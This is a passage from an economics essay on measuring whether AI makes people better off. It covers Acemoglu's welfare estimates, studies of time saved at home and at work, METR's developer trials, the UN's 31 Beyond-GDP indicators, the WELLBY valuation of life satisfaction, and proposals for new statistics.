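He also left out gains from better science because he thought large advances unlikely within ten years. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write that AI already seems to be speeding up research. One of their examples is the 2026 resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A proof doesn't immediately raise consumption, but it makes leaving out such gains harder to defend than it was in 2024.

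Acemoglu calls the exercise behind the 0.72% figure "an extremely preliminary attempt" and its numbers "merely suggestive", which gives little basis for treating the figure as a forecast. He also notes that only a fraction of advertising revenue, especially from Google search, will come from manipulation. His narrower claim is that some of the GDP that AI adds may not benefit consumers. This requires only that some of the new tasks are bad, which the TikTok results make plausible.

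### The loss beside the expected gains

Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, a summary for MIT's business school, reports that GDP could rise while overall welfare falls. Acemoglu's estimates imply a small welfare gain when added together, though he does not add them himself. He expects AI to cut the cost of existing tasks enough to raise consumption by 0.93% to 1.16% over ten years. Subtracting the 0.72% welfare loss from harmful output leaves a gain of about 0.2% to 0.4%, roughly a tenth of the 3% or so by which GDP would appear to rise.

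Investment could widen the gap between GDP and welfare. Acemoglu estimates that a large investment boom would raise the GDP gain from cost savings to between 1.4% and 1.56%. The extra growth wouldn't benefit consumers, because they would have to consume less to pay for the machines. Cowen replies that welfare depends on consumer and producer surplus, and that the cost of added investment doesn't cancel an innovation's benefits. He is right that investment can bring large benefits, but Acemoglu's formula already includes the output that the machines produce. Acemoglu objects to counting the cost of building them as a further gain.

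The size of the gain depends on Acemoglu's forecast for total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital). He expects AI to raise it by no more than 0.66% in ten years. By mid-2026 the data had not contradicted him. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity was still small and that the recent pickup probably had earlier causes. That July he said in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026) that he would revise his estimate up "a little bit, but not radically". The forecasts in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* run as high as 13.4% over six years.

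### What could replace the borrowed ratio

The forecasts that the MIT Stone Center compares use roughly the same four inputs: the share of tasks AI can affect, the share where using it is profitable, the savings on each task and labour's share of costs. None of these accounts for output that harms people, so a higher productivity forecast doesn't show how much of the added output is harmful. Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of that harm depends on evidence from two apps and one group of students.

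A better estimate would drop revenue altogether and use this for each product:

Effect on welfare = number of people affected × average existence value + company's profit

The average includes non-users, and the formula adds profit because the welfare of the company's owners also counts. Researchers would have to repeat the campus experiment with AI products such as companion apps, essay writers and video generators, and with adults of all ages. Bursztyn and colleagues also call for research on the wider population, since the size of the effect probably differs outside universities.

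Estimating AI's own contribution requires comparing a product with AI to the same product without it. Acemoglu's recent views suggest comparing algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. He said on Conversations with Tyler that he would leave people free to say what they like but regulate the algorithms that exploit users' weaknesses, and that people would adjust quickly to a feed showing only accounts they had chosen, in order of posting. An experiment could ask one group of users what they would pay to close an app with an algorithmic feed, and another group what they would pay to close the same app with a chronological feed. The difference would show how much of the harm comes from the algorithm.

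## Time saved and what people do with it

Researchers can value an app by paying people to stop using it, but this method covers one product at a time, and AI has too many uses for them to cover them all that way. Time is a simpler unit. Everyone has 24 hours a day, so an hour that AI saves on a tax return must be spent on something else, and time diaries or browsing logs can show what. A study that tracked browsing on American home computers before and after ChatGPT's release found that households that adopted it spent far more time on leisure sites and no less on useful ones.

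### Hours as a measure of welfare

The economist Gary Becker set out the theory in 1965. In his model, households don't get satisfaction directly from what they buy. They combine purchases with their own time to make what they want, such as a meal, a clean house or an evening at the cinema. Each of these has a full price:

Full price = cost of the goods + hours needed × value of an hour

Suppose the ingredients for a dinner cost $10, planning and cooking it take an hour, and the cook values an hour at $20. The full price is $30. If an AI assistant cuts the time to half an hour by planning the menu and ordering the food, the full price drops to $20. The cook gains as much as if the ingredients had become free, but GDP still includes $10 of groceries.

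Diane Coyle and Leonard Nakamura have proposed a welfare measure that would combine how people divide their time between paid work, housework and leisure with how they feel during each activity. They recommend that statisticians start with experimental accounts of time use and well-being, focused on how digital services have changed people's days. Official time-use surveys already collect some of the data.

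An account of how people spend their time can't count one benefit several times, as a sum of survey valuations can, because the hours in a day are fixed. But it needs a judgement about whether more time on something is good or bad. People gain from spending an hour less on forms but lose from spending an hour less with friends, and cooking is a chore for some and a pleasure for others. The referee who valued Facebook by the hours people spend on it treated all those hours as valuable output, but they would count as a loss if they were a chore.

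### What an hour is worth

Economists usually value an hour of saved time at the person's wage. Someone who can choose her hours works until the after-tax pay for another hour is no longer worth the free time she would give up. If that pay is $30, an hour that AI saves her is worth about $30. Most employees can't choose their hours so freely, so their wage may be higher or lower than the value of their time.

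Another rate for valuing time is replacement cost, the price of hiring someone else to do the task. It suits chores but not leisure, since nobody can hire a person to watch a film for them. AI also makes it a poor measure. If a translator charges $80 for a letter, this method values translating it at home at $80. Once a free AI assistant can do the job, the cheapest replacement costs nothing, so the method values the hours the assistant saves at zero.

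Researchers can also ask people how they feel during each activity. If someone rates filling in forms at 2 out of 10 and seeing friends at 8, spending an hour with friends instead of on forms raises her rating for that hour by six points. Unlike valuing the hour at her wage, this reflects how much she dislikes the forms. But the result is not in money, and people who feel the same may give different ratings.

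The hourly rate used to value saved time can determine whether the total value rises or falls. Suppose a lawyer earns $100 an hour and a carer $16, and AI saves each of them two hours a week. The next year the lawyer saves three hours a week, and the carer, whose employer has cancelled the software, saves none. The weekly saving rises from $232 to $300 if each person's time is valued at their own wage, but falls by a quarter if both are valued at the same rate, because the total drops from four hours to three.

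| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved per week | 4 | 3 |
| Value at each person's own wage | $232 | $300 |
| Value at $30 an hour for everyone | $120 | $90 |

The gain from AI rises by 29% when people's saved hours are valued at their own wages and falls by 25% when they are valued at a common rate. The first method measures what the labour market would pay for the hours, while the second treats a carer's free evening as worth as much as a lawyer's. A statistician who publishes one total has to choose between them.

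Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). Half of the hours that AI saved went to 8% of workers. When the researchers valued each hour by household income, 10% of workers held 68% of the total value. In households earning $100,000 or more, 54% of workers saved at least an hour a week, compared with 19% in households earning under $50,000. Valuing hours by income therefore gives extra weight to people who already save the most.

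### Browsing at home before and after ChatGPT

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) is the largest study of time saved outside work. It uses 2021 to 2024 records of more than 200,000 US households from Comscore, a company that logs everything households browse on their computers in return for incentives such as free software. A language model sorted 160,000 websites into productive ones (such as search engines, online courses and shops), leisure ones (such as Facebook and the streaming site Twitch) and mixed ones (such as YouTube).

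Comparing ChatGPT users with non-users would mislead, because people often adopt it when their lives change. Someone who loses her job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, even though ChatGPT didn't cause the job search. Blank and colleagues therefore used households' browsing habits from before ChatGPT existed. They had a language model list five main activities for each website and judge how many of them ChatGPT could help with. Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet scored five out of five, and Netflix scored zero. They measured a household's exposure as the share of its 2021 browsing time that it spent on sites scoring four or five.

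By the end of 2024, 20% of the most exposed third of households had used ChatGPT, compared with 12% of the least exposed third. The researchers compared changes in browsing between 2022 and 2024 across 42,886 households, matching high-exposure households with low-exposure ones of the same income, age group and metropolitan area. They attributed the difference in browsing to the difference in adoption. This is an instrumental-variable estimate, which is valid only if the 2021 habits affected later changes in browsing through ChatGPT alone.

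By this estimate, adopting ChatGPT multiplied a household's leisure browsing by 4.5 and its total browsing by 3.5. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, did not change detectably (the estimate was a 1% rise). Leisure's share of browsing rose by 31 percentage points. Search engines' share fell by 18 points and news sites' by 4, while games' share rose by 10.

In the half-hour around each ChatGPT visit, people spent 80% of their browsing time on productive sites, about 25 percentage points more than similar households that never used ChatGPT. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT speeds up useful tasks and that people spend the time they save on leisure.

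A 4.5-fold rise in leisure browsing is hard to believe. Raising exposure by one standard deviation, a typical difference between households, raised leisure browsing by about 4% and adoption by 2.5 percentage points. The method attributes the whole 4% to the extra 2.5% of households that adopted, which implies an enormous change in each of them. It would also magnify any other small difference between exposed and unexposed households about 40 times. The 95% confidence interval for leisure browsing runs from an 11% rise to an 18-fold one.

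One such difference could be whether a household has a student. Sites that score highly for exposure include many study tools, and a household whose teenager used them in 2021 may have no student by 2024, leaving more time for games. Two results count against this explanation: exposed and unexposed households changed their browsing in parallel during 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and adopters' share of time on education sites did not fall.

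The larger difficulty is that the data don't show where the extra leisure browsing time came from. If adopters spent as long as before on productive sites, ChatGPT freed no time there. Their total computer time rose, so the additional leisure browsing must have replaced something the data don't cover, such as television, sleep or time on a phone. Comscore's data include only home computers, so a household that moved its evening viewing from the television to a laptop would show more leisure browsing without having more leisure. Someone who began looking things up on a phone would seem to spend less time on useful tasks.

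### From browsing time to a productivity figure

Blank and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. They observe how long people spend online but not what they get done, so the figure comes from a model in Becker's tradition. In the model, a household divides its time online between useful tasks and leisure, and each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before.

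The researchers first need to know what people do when they have more time online. To measure this, they use rain, which keeps people indoors. When bad weather raises total browsing by 10%, productive browsing rises by about 9% and leisure browsing by about 14%, so productive browsing behaves like a necessity and leisure browsing like a luxury. For each 1% increase in total browsing, the two responses are 0.931% and 1.374%, a ratio of 0.68.

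The model applies this ratio to the households that adopted ChatGPT. Their leisure browsing grew by a factor of 4.5, so if ChatGPT had not helped with useful tasks, productive browsing should have grown by a factor of 4.5 to the power 0.68, or about 2.8. It grew by a factor of 1.01. The model attributes the whole gap to efficiency, which gives a gain of 176% (2.79 divided by 1.01 is 2.76). The lower figure of 76% assumes that ChatGPT also improves leisure, by half as much as it improves useful tasks, and uses a middle value for how quickly people tire of extra tasks.

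The result is easy to misread as a doubling of speed. It measures how much less time people spend on useful tasks than they otherwise would. The speed-up needed to produce that fall depends on how people respond when tasks get quicker:

(1 + speed gain)^(1 − η) = 1 + published gain

Here η is the extent to which people do more tasks when each takes less time. If η were zero, people would do the same number of tasks, and doubling the speed would halve the time. In the researchers' preferred setting η is 0.84, so people use most of the time they save to do more tasks, and only an enormous speed-up could reduce their total time by much. With this value, the formula converts the 76% gain into a 32-fold speed-up and the 176% gain into a speed-up of about 500-fold.

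Every combination of assumptions the researchers tabulate implies that useful tasks became at least 23 times faster on average. Their own favourable example, a leaking tap, gives a gain of only 10 to 15 times, with two minutes of ChatGPT replacing 20 to 30 minutes of forums and videos. They also compare their estimate of 76% to 176% with workplace experiments, such as one in which ChatGPT cut professional writing time by 40%, but those experiments measured speed directly.

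The model depends on the leisure estimate being right, on rainy-day behaviour applying to a household whose browsing has more than tripled, and on ChatGPT being the only thing holding productive browsing down. If leisure browsing is at the bottom of its confidence interval and everything else is unchanged, the estimated gain falls from 176% to about 6%. The evidence that households use ChatGPT mainly for useful tasks is much stronger than the evidence for any particular size of gain.

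### Hours saved at work

Researchers have asked workers how much time AI saves them. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Of these, 51.8% had used generative AI for work, and 37.4% had done so in the previous week. Those who had used it that week said AI had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the cut is 1.4%. About half of the users had saved almost nothing, and a few had saved more than 20%.

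Suh and Oh also asked workers to rate their current output, counting their output before they used AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, practically zero. If people had put all the saved time into the same work, each 1% of time saved would have raised output by about 1%. The estimated rise was zero, with a confidence interval of about 0.3 points either way. Imprecise answers weaken the measured relationship, so the true one may be stronger. 36% of users said their output had fallen, often because they were not yet used to the tools.

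The researchers argue that workers took the time they saved as leisure on the job, meaning time at work when they aren't working. They report that this leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time. But if users stay at work as long as before, a 3.8% cut in active work should add about 3 points. Either leisure took up less than half of the saved time, or the 1.3 points describe the whole workforce, which saved a similar 1.4%.

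With output held constant, saving 10% of working time was associated with job satisfaction about 0.4 points higher on a scale from −5 to 5. When an employer pays the same wage for the same output, GDP doesn't change even though the worker has an easier day. An idle half-hour at a desk is probably worth less to her than half an hour at home, so valuing it at her full wage would overstate the gain.

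The longest-running American figures on time saved come from a quarterly survey reported in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). People who used generative AI for work in the past week estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Non-users count as saving zero hours.

| Quarter | Share of all US work hours saved |
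|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 1.41% |
| January–March 2025 | 1.62% |
| April–June 2025 | 1.81% |
| July–September 2025 | 1.75% |
| October–December 2025 | 2.00% |
| January–March 2026 | 2.16% |
| April–June 2026 | 2.17% |

Averaged over all workers, a time saving of 2.17% is about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week. According to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of workers used AI for work in the latest quarter, so the average user saved a little over two hours a week. Workers used AI during 6.3% of all work hours. If all the savings came in those hours, people did in 6.3 hours what would otherwise have taken about 8.5, saving about a quarter of the time. In a timed experiment in 2023, consultants using GPT-4 finished suitable tasks 25% faster, so the workers' answers are at least plausible.

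The highest answer is "more than 4" hours, so someone who saves five hours and someone who saves fifteen give the same answer, much as the $500 limit did not distinguish among the most enthusiastic AI users. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers save eight hours or more. Even if each of them saved exactly eight hours, and everyone else who reported saving time saved exactly one, the average would be 58 minutes per worker. That is above the quarterly survey's 52 minutes, although the two surveys recruit and define workers differently.

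People also use AI unevenly, which national averages don't show. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 14,000 workers which of ten tasks central to their occupation they did, and which of those they did with AI. They call adoption "widespread but shallow" because more than 20% of workers use AI in four out of five occupations, but there is no task for which more than 70% use it. People doing almost the same work differ in whether they use AI, so the time saved nationally could grow a great deal without better models.

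These results also bear on the time savings that AI companies estimate from their chat logs. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations in one such dataset counted as editing written material, but only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that lists editing as a task. Most of the editing was probably part of some other task, such as drafting a contract, and the logs rarely show the user's occupation.

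Scientists report much bigger time savings from AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that scientists said they save nearly seven hours a week on average and put most of that time into more research. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) notes that the study's 637 scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users.

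Some of the seven hours saved may go to checking AI output. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. If the seven hours don't already allow for this, someone who spends a quarter of them checking saves a little over five. The remaining hours may also produce less than they used to. In the same survey, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, so time saved on writing code may only add to the hypotheses waiting for laboratory tests.

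### Self-reports against the clock

The surveys ask people to imagine doing their work without AI, and people may be bad at this. The best-known test is a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. According to a summary on Dubach's blog, 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), but believed it had made them 20% faster.

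That trial used the tools of early 2025 and people who knew their code very well, so it is weak evidence about an office worker drafting emails today. Its lasting importance is the 39-point gap between what participants believed and what was measured. If AI users in the Korean and American surveys misjudge their time savings by anything like that much, the errors in the published estimates of 1.4% and 2.17% could be larger than the estimates themselves.

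Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include a slowdown. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why METR doesn't trust these figures. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most. METR's timings were also unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once.

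Timed trials have a selection problem that grows as the tools improve, while self-reports show large and unstable gains. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The largest speed-up within the follow-up trial's intervals was only 1.6 times, a 38% cut in task time. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown.

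InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports the opposite trend in a yearly survey by the software company Atlassian. The share of developers who said they save ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26%. The tools did not get worse over that year, but people may have become more realistic about their savings, or Atlassian may have surveyed a different mix of developers.

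The wording of the question also inflates the answers, because AI leads people to do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. An analyst might use AI to make a 20-page slide deck in one hour instead of six. He can truthfully report saving five hours, but without AI he would have written a short email, so he has lost almost an hour. This may partly explain why METR's respondents reported a much larger gain in speed than in value.

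### Where the hours go

A saved hour improves someone's life only if they get something they want from it. Valuing that hour at the wage assumes they do. Leisure browsing includes social media feeds, which many users say they would rather watch less, and an hour of regretted scrolling could be worth less than the chore it replaced. The findings of Blank and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, since the clearest rise was in games and the 1.4 percentage point change in social media's share was too small to distinguish from zero.

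Time saved at work may go to the employer. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 66% of people at workplaces where almost everyone uses AI said their employer now expects more work from them, compared with 25% where only a few do. The high-use workplaces may have been more demanding to begin with. But the pattern is what we would expect if early users keep the time they save until their colleagues catch up and managers raise targets. The gain then appears in the firm's output, which GDP already counts.

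Fortune (2026) reports that people often spend saved time on more work. TechIntelPro's *ActivTrak 2026 Report* (2026) describes computer activity data on 163,638 employees between 2023 and 2025 from ActivTrak, a company that sells monitoring software. Their average workday became 2% shorter, but weekend work rose by more than 40%, and uninterrupted work fell to its lowest level in three years. The data have no comparison group, so they can't be used to determine how much of this AI caused.

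When AI saves one person time, it can create work for someone else. In Atlassian's survey, engineering managers said they spend more time than developers do managing and correcting AI output. If a developer saves two hours on a piece of code and her manager spends an extra hour finding its mistakes, the firm has saved one hour, but a survey of developers alone would record two.

Valuing time at the wage fails when AI takes someone's job. Suppose a translator who earned $30 an hour for a 40-hour week loses her job. She loses $1,200 a week and gains 40 hours, which at her old wage are also worth $1,200, so the measure would show that she is no worse off. But the wage is the right value for an hour only if she would willingly have given up that much pay for it, and she didn't choose to lose her job. If the extra hours are worth $10 each to her, she is $800 a week worse off. They may be worth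 even less, since unemployed people tend to be unhappier than their loss of income alone would explain.

Surveys of employed people would not record the harm to a woman who lost her job. If a former colleague now does both their jobs with the help of AI, he will report many hours saved, although he works as long as before and she has 40 free hours she doesn't want. To avoid counting those hours as a benefit, researchers compiling a time account have to ask people without work whether they want a job, and record the free time of those who do separately from chosen leisure.

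## Measures that governments could use

Governments can do things that most academic researchers can't, such as repeating a large survey every year or giving an AI service to some districts before others. To show whether AI makes people better off, the figures they produce have to pass five tests:

- Do they count benefits that people get for free?
- Do they leave out spending that only offsets a harm, such as paying to screen out cloned-voice calls?
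- Do they still give the right answer once everyone has the tool, as when a whole class uses the same essay writer?
- Do they hold up when users are wrong about what helps them?
- Can statisticians trace a change to AI?

GDP does not fully meet any of the five criteria. The Stanford surveys of consumer surplus count free benefits and include questions specifically about AI, but they fail the other three criteria.

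### The UN's 31 indicators

In the Pact for the Future, a 2024 declaration, United Nations member states asked the Secretary-General for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. In May 2025 he appointed 14 experts, including Joseph Stiglitz, who had led the 2009 commission on the same subject. Their report, *Counting What Counts* (UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026), proposed 31 indicators that every country could report and adapt.

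| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Conflict deaths, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household disposable income, life satisfaction, loneliness, time spent on unpaid work |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, women's hourly pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Value of buildings and equipment, trust in other people |

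Close to half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets UN members set themselves for 2030, so many countries already collect the data.

The experts write that judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone "would be myopic", since faster productivity growth could come with mass unemployment and new weapons. They also expect much of the value of free digital services to stay outside GDP even after countries adopt the 2025 accounting rules. Yet none of their indicators measures AI use or the value of free services. The closest is the share of people with computing skills, which they concede doesn't fully capture who gets the opportunities and who bears the risks. They left technology out because they wanted to measure outcomes. This is sensible for AI, since a count of users would rise with spam operations as well as with tutoring.

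Household disposable income has much the same faults as GDP. A free assistant adds nothing to it, and a family that starts paying for call screening has the same disposable income as before. The loneliness indicator is better because, if companion chatbots leave people lonelier, more people should report being lonely, even if they enjoy the chatbots and would pay to keep them.

The security indicators are the murder rate and the share of people who feel safe walking alone after dark, so a country could lose billions to voice-cloning scams without either indicator changing. The experts accept that theft may be more common than violence in many places, and they want researchers to develop a broader security index.

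The figures also arrive late for a technology that changes every few months. In early 2026 the newest data on healthy life expectancy were for 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Only 46% of countries produce figures on unpaid work, and those that do produce them once every five years on average.

Member states began discussing the proposals in May 2026. The United Nations first chose Spain and Guyana to lead the talks, but its log lists Spain and Malaysia as leaders since November. A paper of 4 September, which drew on more than 160 submissions, describes an emerging approach of a few internationally comparable indicators with room for national additions. Governments disagree about whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single index. Under a roadmap released in November, consultations on particular themes come next and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.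 In *Towards A New Compass of Progress*, a UN University commentary, Tsuyuki-Tomlinson (2026) writes that this may take years, but that AI's effect on jobs could give governments a reason to adopt well-being targets.

Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data, and the UK tracks 59 indicators of its own. IISD, a Canadian research institute, reports that Indonesia, Ghana and three other countries are working out what their existing statistics can support.

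### Household accounts and time diaries

The 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA) has a chapter on well-being, and the draft of the United Nations' *Measuring well-being* sorts measures by how far they are from the main accounts. Household income, consumption and wealth are already in those accounts. Unpaid housework goes in an extended account that countries can compile separately. Life satisfaction, crime and social cohesion are outside the SNA, because it measures what an economy produces rather than how people's lives turn out.

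Governments could usefully publish a standard breakdown of households by income tenth. If AI raised profits while cutting office workers' pay, GDP could grow while disposable income fell in the middle tenths, and the breakdown would show that fall. Better figures don't guarantee attention, however. IPSP (2026), a panel of social scientists, notes that economists and the media still concentrate on GDP per person, even though household income and consumption series already track household welfare closely.

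An account of unpaid work could show a drop in output when AI saves people time. Statisticians often value such work at its replacement cost, the hours worked times the wage of someone hired to do it. If a person spends two hours translating a letter and a translator earns $40 an hour, the translation is valued at $80. If a free AI assistant cuts the time to five minutes, the same translation is valued at about $3. Counting letters translated instead of hours would solve the problem, but few household tasks are as easy to count.

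A free AI assistant could appear in the account for free platforms, which countries can choose whether to compile. The papers prepared for the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA) include one on valuing free products in a satellite account and one on AI (Van de Ven and Zwijnenburg, 2024). Advisers to Britain's national statistician called it "a shame" that the draft well-being chapter did not recommend any particular measures (UK Statistics Authority, *National Statisticians Committee for Advice on Standards for Economic Statistics Papers*, 2024). The target for putting the new rules into practice is 2029–30 (Harper, *The 2025 SNA and measuring well-being and sustainability*, 2025).

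Time-use surveys come closer to passing the tests. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has asked people since 2003 to list their activities from the previous day, and in some years also to rate how they felt. Respondents don't have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, which is the flaw in surveys of time saved. If AI cuts the hours people spend on forms and they see more of their friends, the diaries will record both changes, but they can't show that AI caused either one.

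### A money value for life satisfaction

Life satisfaction surveys ask people to rate their lives, usually from 0 to 10. Their answers can reflect benefits they get for free, and people who pay to block scam calls have no reason to rate their lives higher than before the calls began. People can also answer without knowing how a product affects them.

The UK government puts a monetary value on changes in life satisfaction. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* uses the WELLBY, a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction for one year. *Measuring life satisfaction*, by the housing charity HACT, gives the recommended value of a WELLBY as £13,000, with a low of £10,000 and a high of £16,000. These figures are in 2019 prices, according to the consultancy State of Life's *Social impact made simpler* (2024), which put the middle figure at £15,300 after inflation by October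 2024.

The low figure is based on the government's value for a year of life in full health, about £70,000. If someone in full health rates their life at about 8, and a life no better than death would rate about 1, a year in full health is worth seven points, at £10,000 per point. The high figure comes from research on how much extra income raises satisfaction by a point, and £13,000 is the midpoint.

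Suppose a council spends £2 million a year on an AI service that helps 10,000 residents with benefit claims and official letters, and a trial finds that it raises their life satisfaction by 0.05 points. The benefit is:

0.05 points × 10,000 people × £13,000 = £6.5 million

The low and high values of a point give benefits of £5 million and £8 million, so the service is worth its cost at either value. But if the trial's confidence interval runs from no effect to 0.1 points, the benefit could be anything from nothing to £13 million. The effect is much less certain than the value of a point, and the Treasury tells analysts to test both. It also warns that people may get used to an improvement, so the benefit may not last as long as the programme.

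HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) requires departments to appraise major spending proposals by all their effects on the well-being of UK residents. Analysts can therefore already use the WELLBY to decide whether to buy an AI system, without changing the national accounts.

The Treasury values a WELLBY the same whether it is gained or lost, which avoids the large gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. It doesn't generally expect WELLBY values to match either amount. For AI, the Stanford mean of $124.50 a month is roughly £1,100 a year, which equals about 0.07 points of life satisfaction for a year at the Treasury's rate. If typical users who gave up AI for a year lost much less than 0.07 points, they may have overrated it. They may also want things that a satisfaction score doesn't reflect, such as knowledge of the news, which Facebook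 users lost when they left.

A WELLBY counts the same for a carer as for a lawyer, unlike an hour of saved time valued at each person's wage. One objection is that a product can change what people want. Someone attached to a companion chatbot may rate her life highly because she now expects less of other people. The life satisfaction scale also stops at 10, so average ratings can't rise indefinitely as GDP can.

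National averages of life satisfaction are too blunt to detect AI's effect. If AI raised life satisfaction by 0.05 points for each of the UK's roughly 55 million adults, the gain would be worth about £36 billion a year, more than 1% of GDP. The UN experts take their life satisfaction figures from the Gallup World Poll, which interviews around 1,000 people a year in most countries. With a typical standard deviation of two points, a poll of that size can't reliably detect a yearly change smaller than about 0.18 points. Interviewing 100,000 people would lower the threshold to under 0.02, but inflation or a change of government could easily move the average by more than that.

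### One number or a dashboard

A government can't tell from a dashboard of 31 indicators whether its country is better off when some rise and others fall. Combining measures into a single number gives an answer, but someone must first decide how much each measure counts.

The UN experts could not agree on a headline number, but they described two options. The simpler one adjusts household disposable income per person for inequality. They left the formula open, but one possibility is to multiply income by one minus the Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has it all. If AI raises average income by 4% and the Gini index from 0.40 to 0.43, the adjusted figure falls by about 1% (1.04 × 0.57 / 0.60 ≈ 0.99). If the formula subtracts only half the Gini index, the figure rises by about 2%. Whether this measure shows AI making people better off can therefore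 depend on how much weight it gives inequality, and economic data can't determine that weight.

The broader option also lowers the income figure when health or the environment falls below a benchmark, and it needs a weight for each. The experts consider equal weights, as in the United Nations' Human Development Index, easy to explain but "essentially arbitrary". Statisticians can instead derive weights from patterns in the data, but this hides the value judgements. Asking experts or the public makes the judgements visible, though the answers depend on who takes part and how the question is asked. Other methods, including the WELLBY, base the weights on how strongly health, income or safety are associated with people's satisfaction with their lives.

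A single adjusted number, such as the Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI), doesn't displace GDP merely by being available. Maryland adopted the GPI in 2010, Vermont wrote it into law in 2012 and Hawaii has its own version, but governments still plan their budgets around GDP and income. The UN experts say GDP persists because it is simple, laws and financial rules refer to it, it has too many rivals, and politicians gain little by switching. The GPI is as simple to quote as GDP, so simplicity can't be the whole explanation.

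The contents of the Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI) are easy to dispute, as Vermont's deductions for murder and divorce show. Politicians who dislike the result can blame the weights, and they often have reason to dislike it. For example, a 2013 study led by Ida Kubiszewski found that GPI per person across 17 countries had stopped rising in about 1978. Governments courting AI investment would probably dispute an index of AI's net benefit in the same way if it included contested harms.

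Governments have agreed on a single index for the narrower purpose of helping to direct development finance. The UN General Assembly adopted the Multidimensional Vulnerability Index in 2024, with a particular focus on small island states (Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari).

A dashboard makes it harder to hide a harm behind a gain, and no government can maximise 31 indicators at once. But anyone can choose which ones to quote. If each indicator were equally likely to rise or fall at random, a minister would still have a better than 98% chance of finding ten improvements. Bizikova, who works at IISD, warns that too many indicators limit a dashboard's use to small groups of decision-makers and specialists. To limit cherry-picking, a government could name in advance the indicators an AI programme is supposed to move, and publish all of them whatever the result.

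The UN experts argue that well-being measures last when governments make them part of budgets, as in Italy and New Zealand, or of regular reports to parliament, as in the Netherlands, but the experts don't show that these countries spend differently as a result.

A money-weighted measure seems better suited to evaluating a single decision than a whole country. An analyst deciding whether to fund a council's AI service can list the people it affects and vary the weights to see if the answer changes. A national index has to do this for everything at once, and critics can dismiss it by rejecting a single weight.

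### New statistics and what they would cost

None of the official measures combines benefits to users, harms to others and a way of tracing either to AI. Statistical offices could add four measures that come closer to doing this.

| Option | Free benefits | Offsetting spending | Everyone has the tool | Users misjudge | Traceable to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation survey with access and existence questions | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
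| AI questions in time diaries | Yes, as hours | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Account of security and fraud | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Randomised access in public services | Yes | Yes | If whole areas get it | Yes | Yes |

Governments could run a yearly survey that asks people for both the access value and the existence value of AI. The Stanford group already asks about access value. Bursztyn and colleagues have asked students about the existence value of TikTok, Instagram and navigation apps, and they call for the same research on the wider population, but no one has yet asked people to put a money value on the existence of AI. If a carefully sampled interview costs around $50, surveying 10,000 adults would cost about $500,000 a year. If respondents were split evenly across seven offers, about 1,400 would see the highest one, compared with about 270 in the Stanford survey,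 so the total would depend much less on a few dozen people refusing that offer.

The survey would have to include people who don't use AI, because other people's use can help or hurt them. Its weakness is that no statistical office could put people's answers to the existence question into effect. The researchers could not arrange a four-week closure even on a single campus, and nobody can switch AI off for a country.

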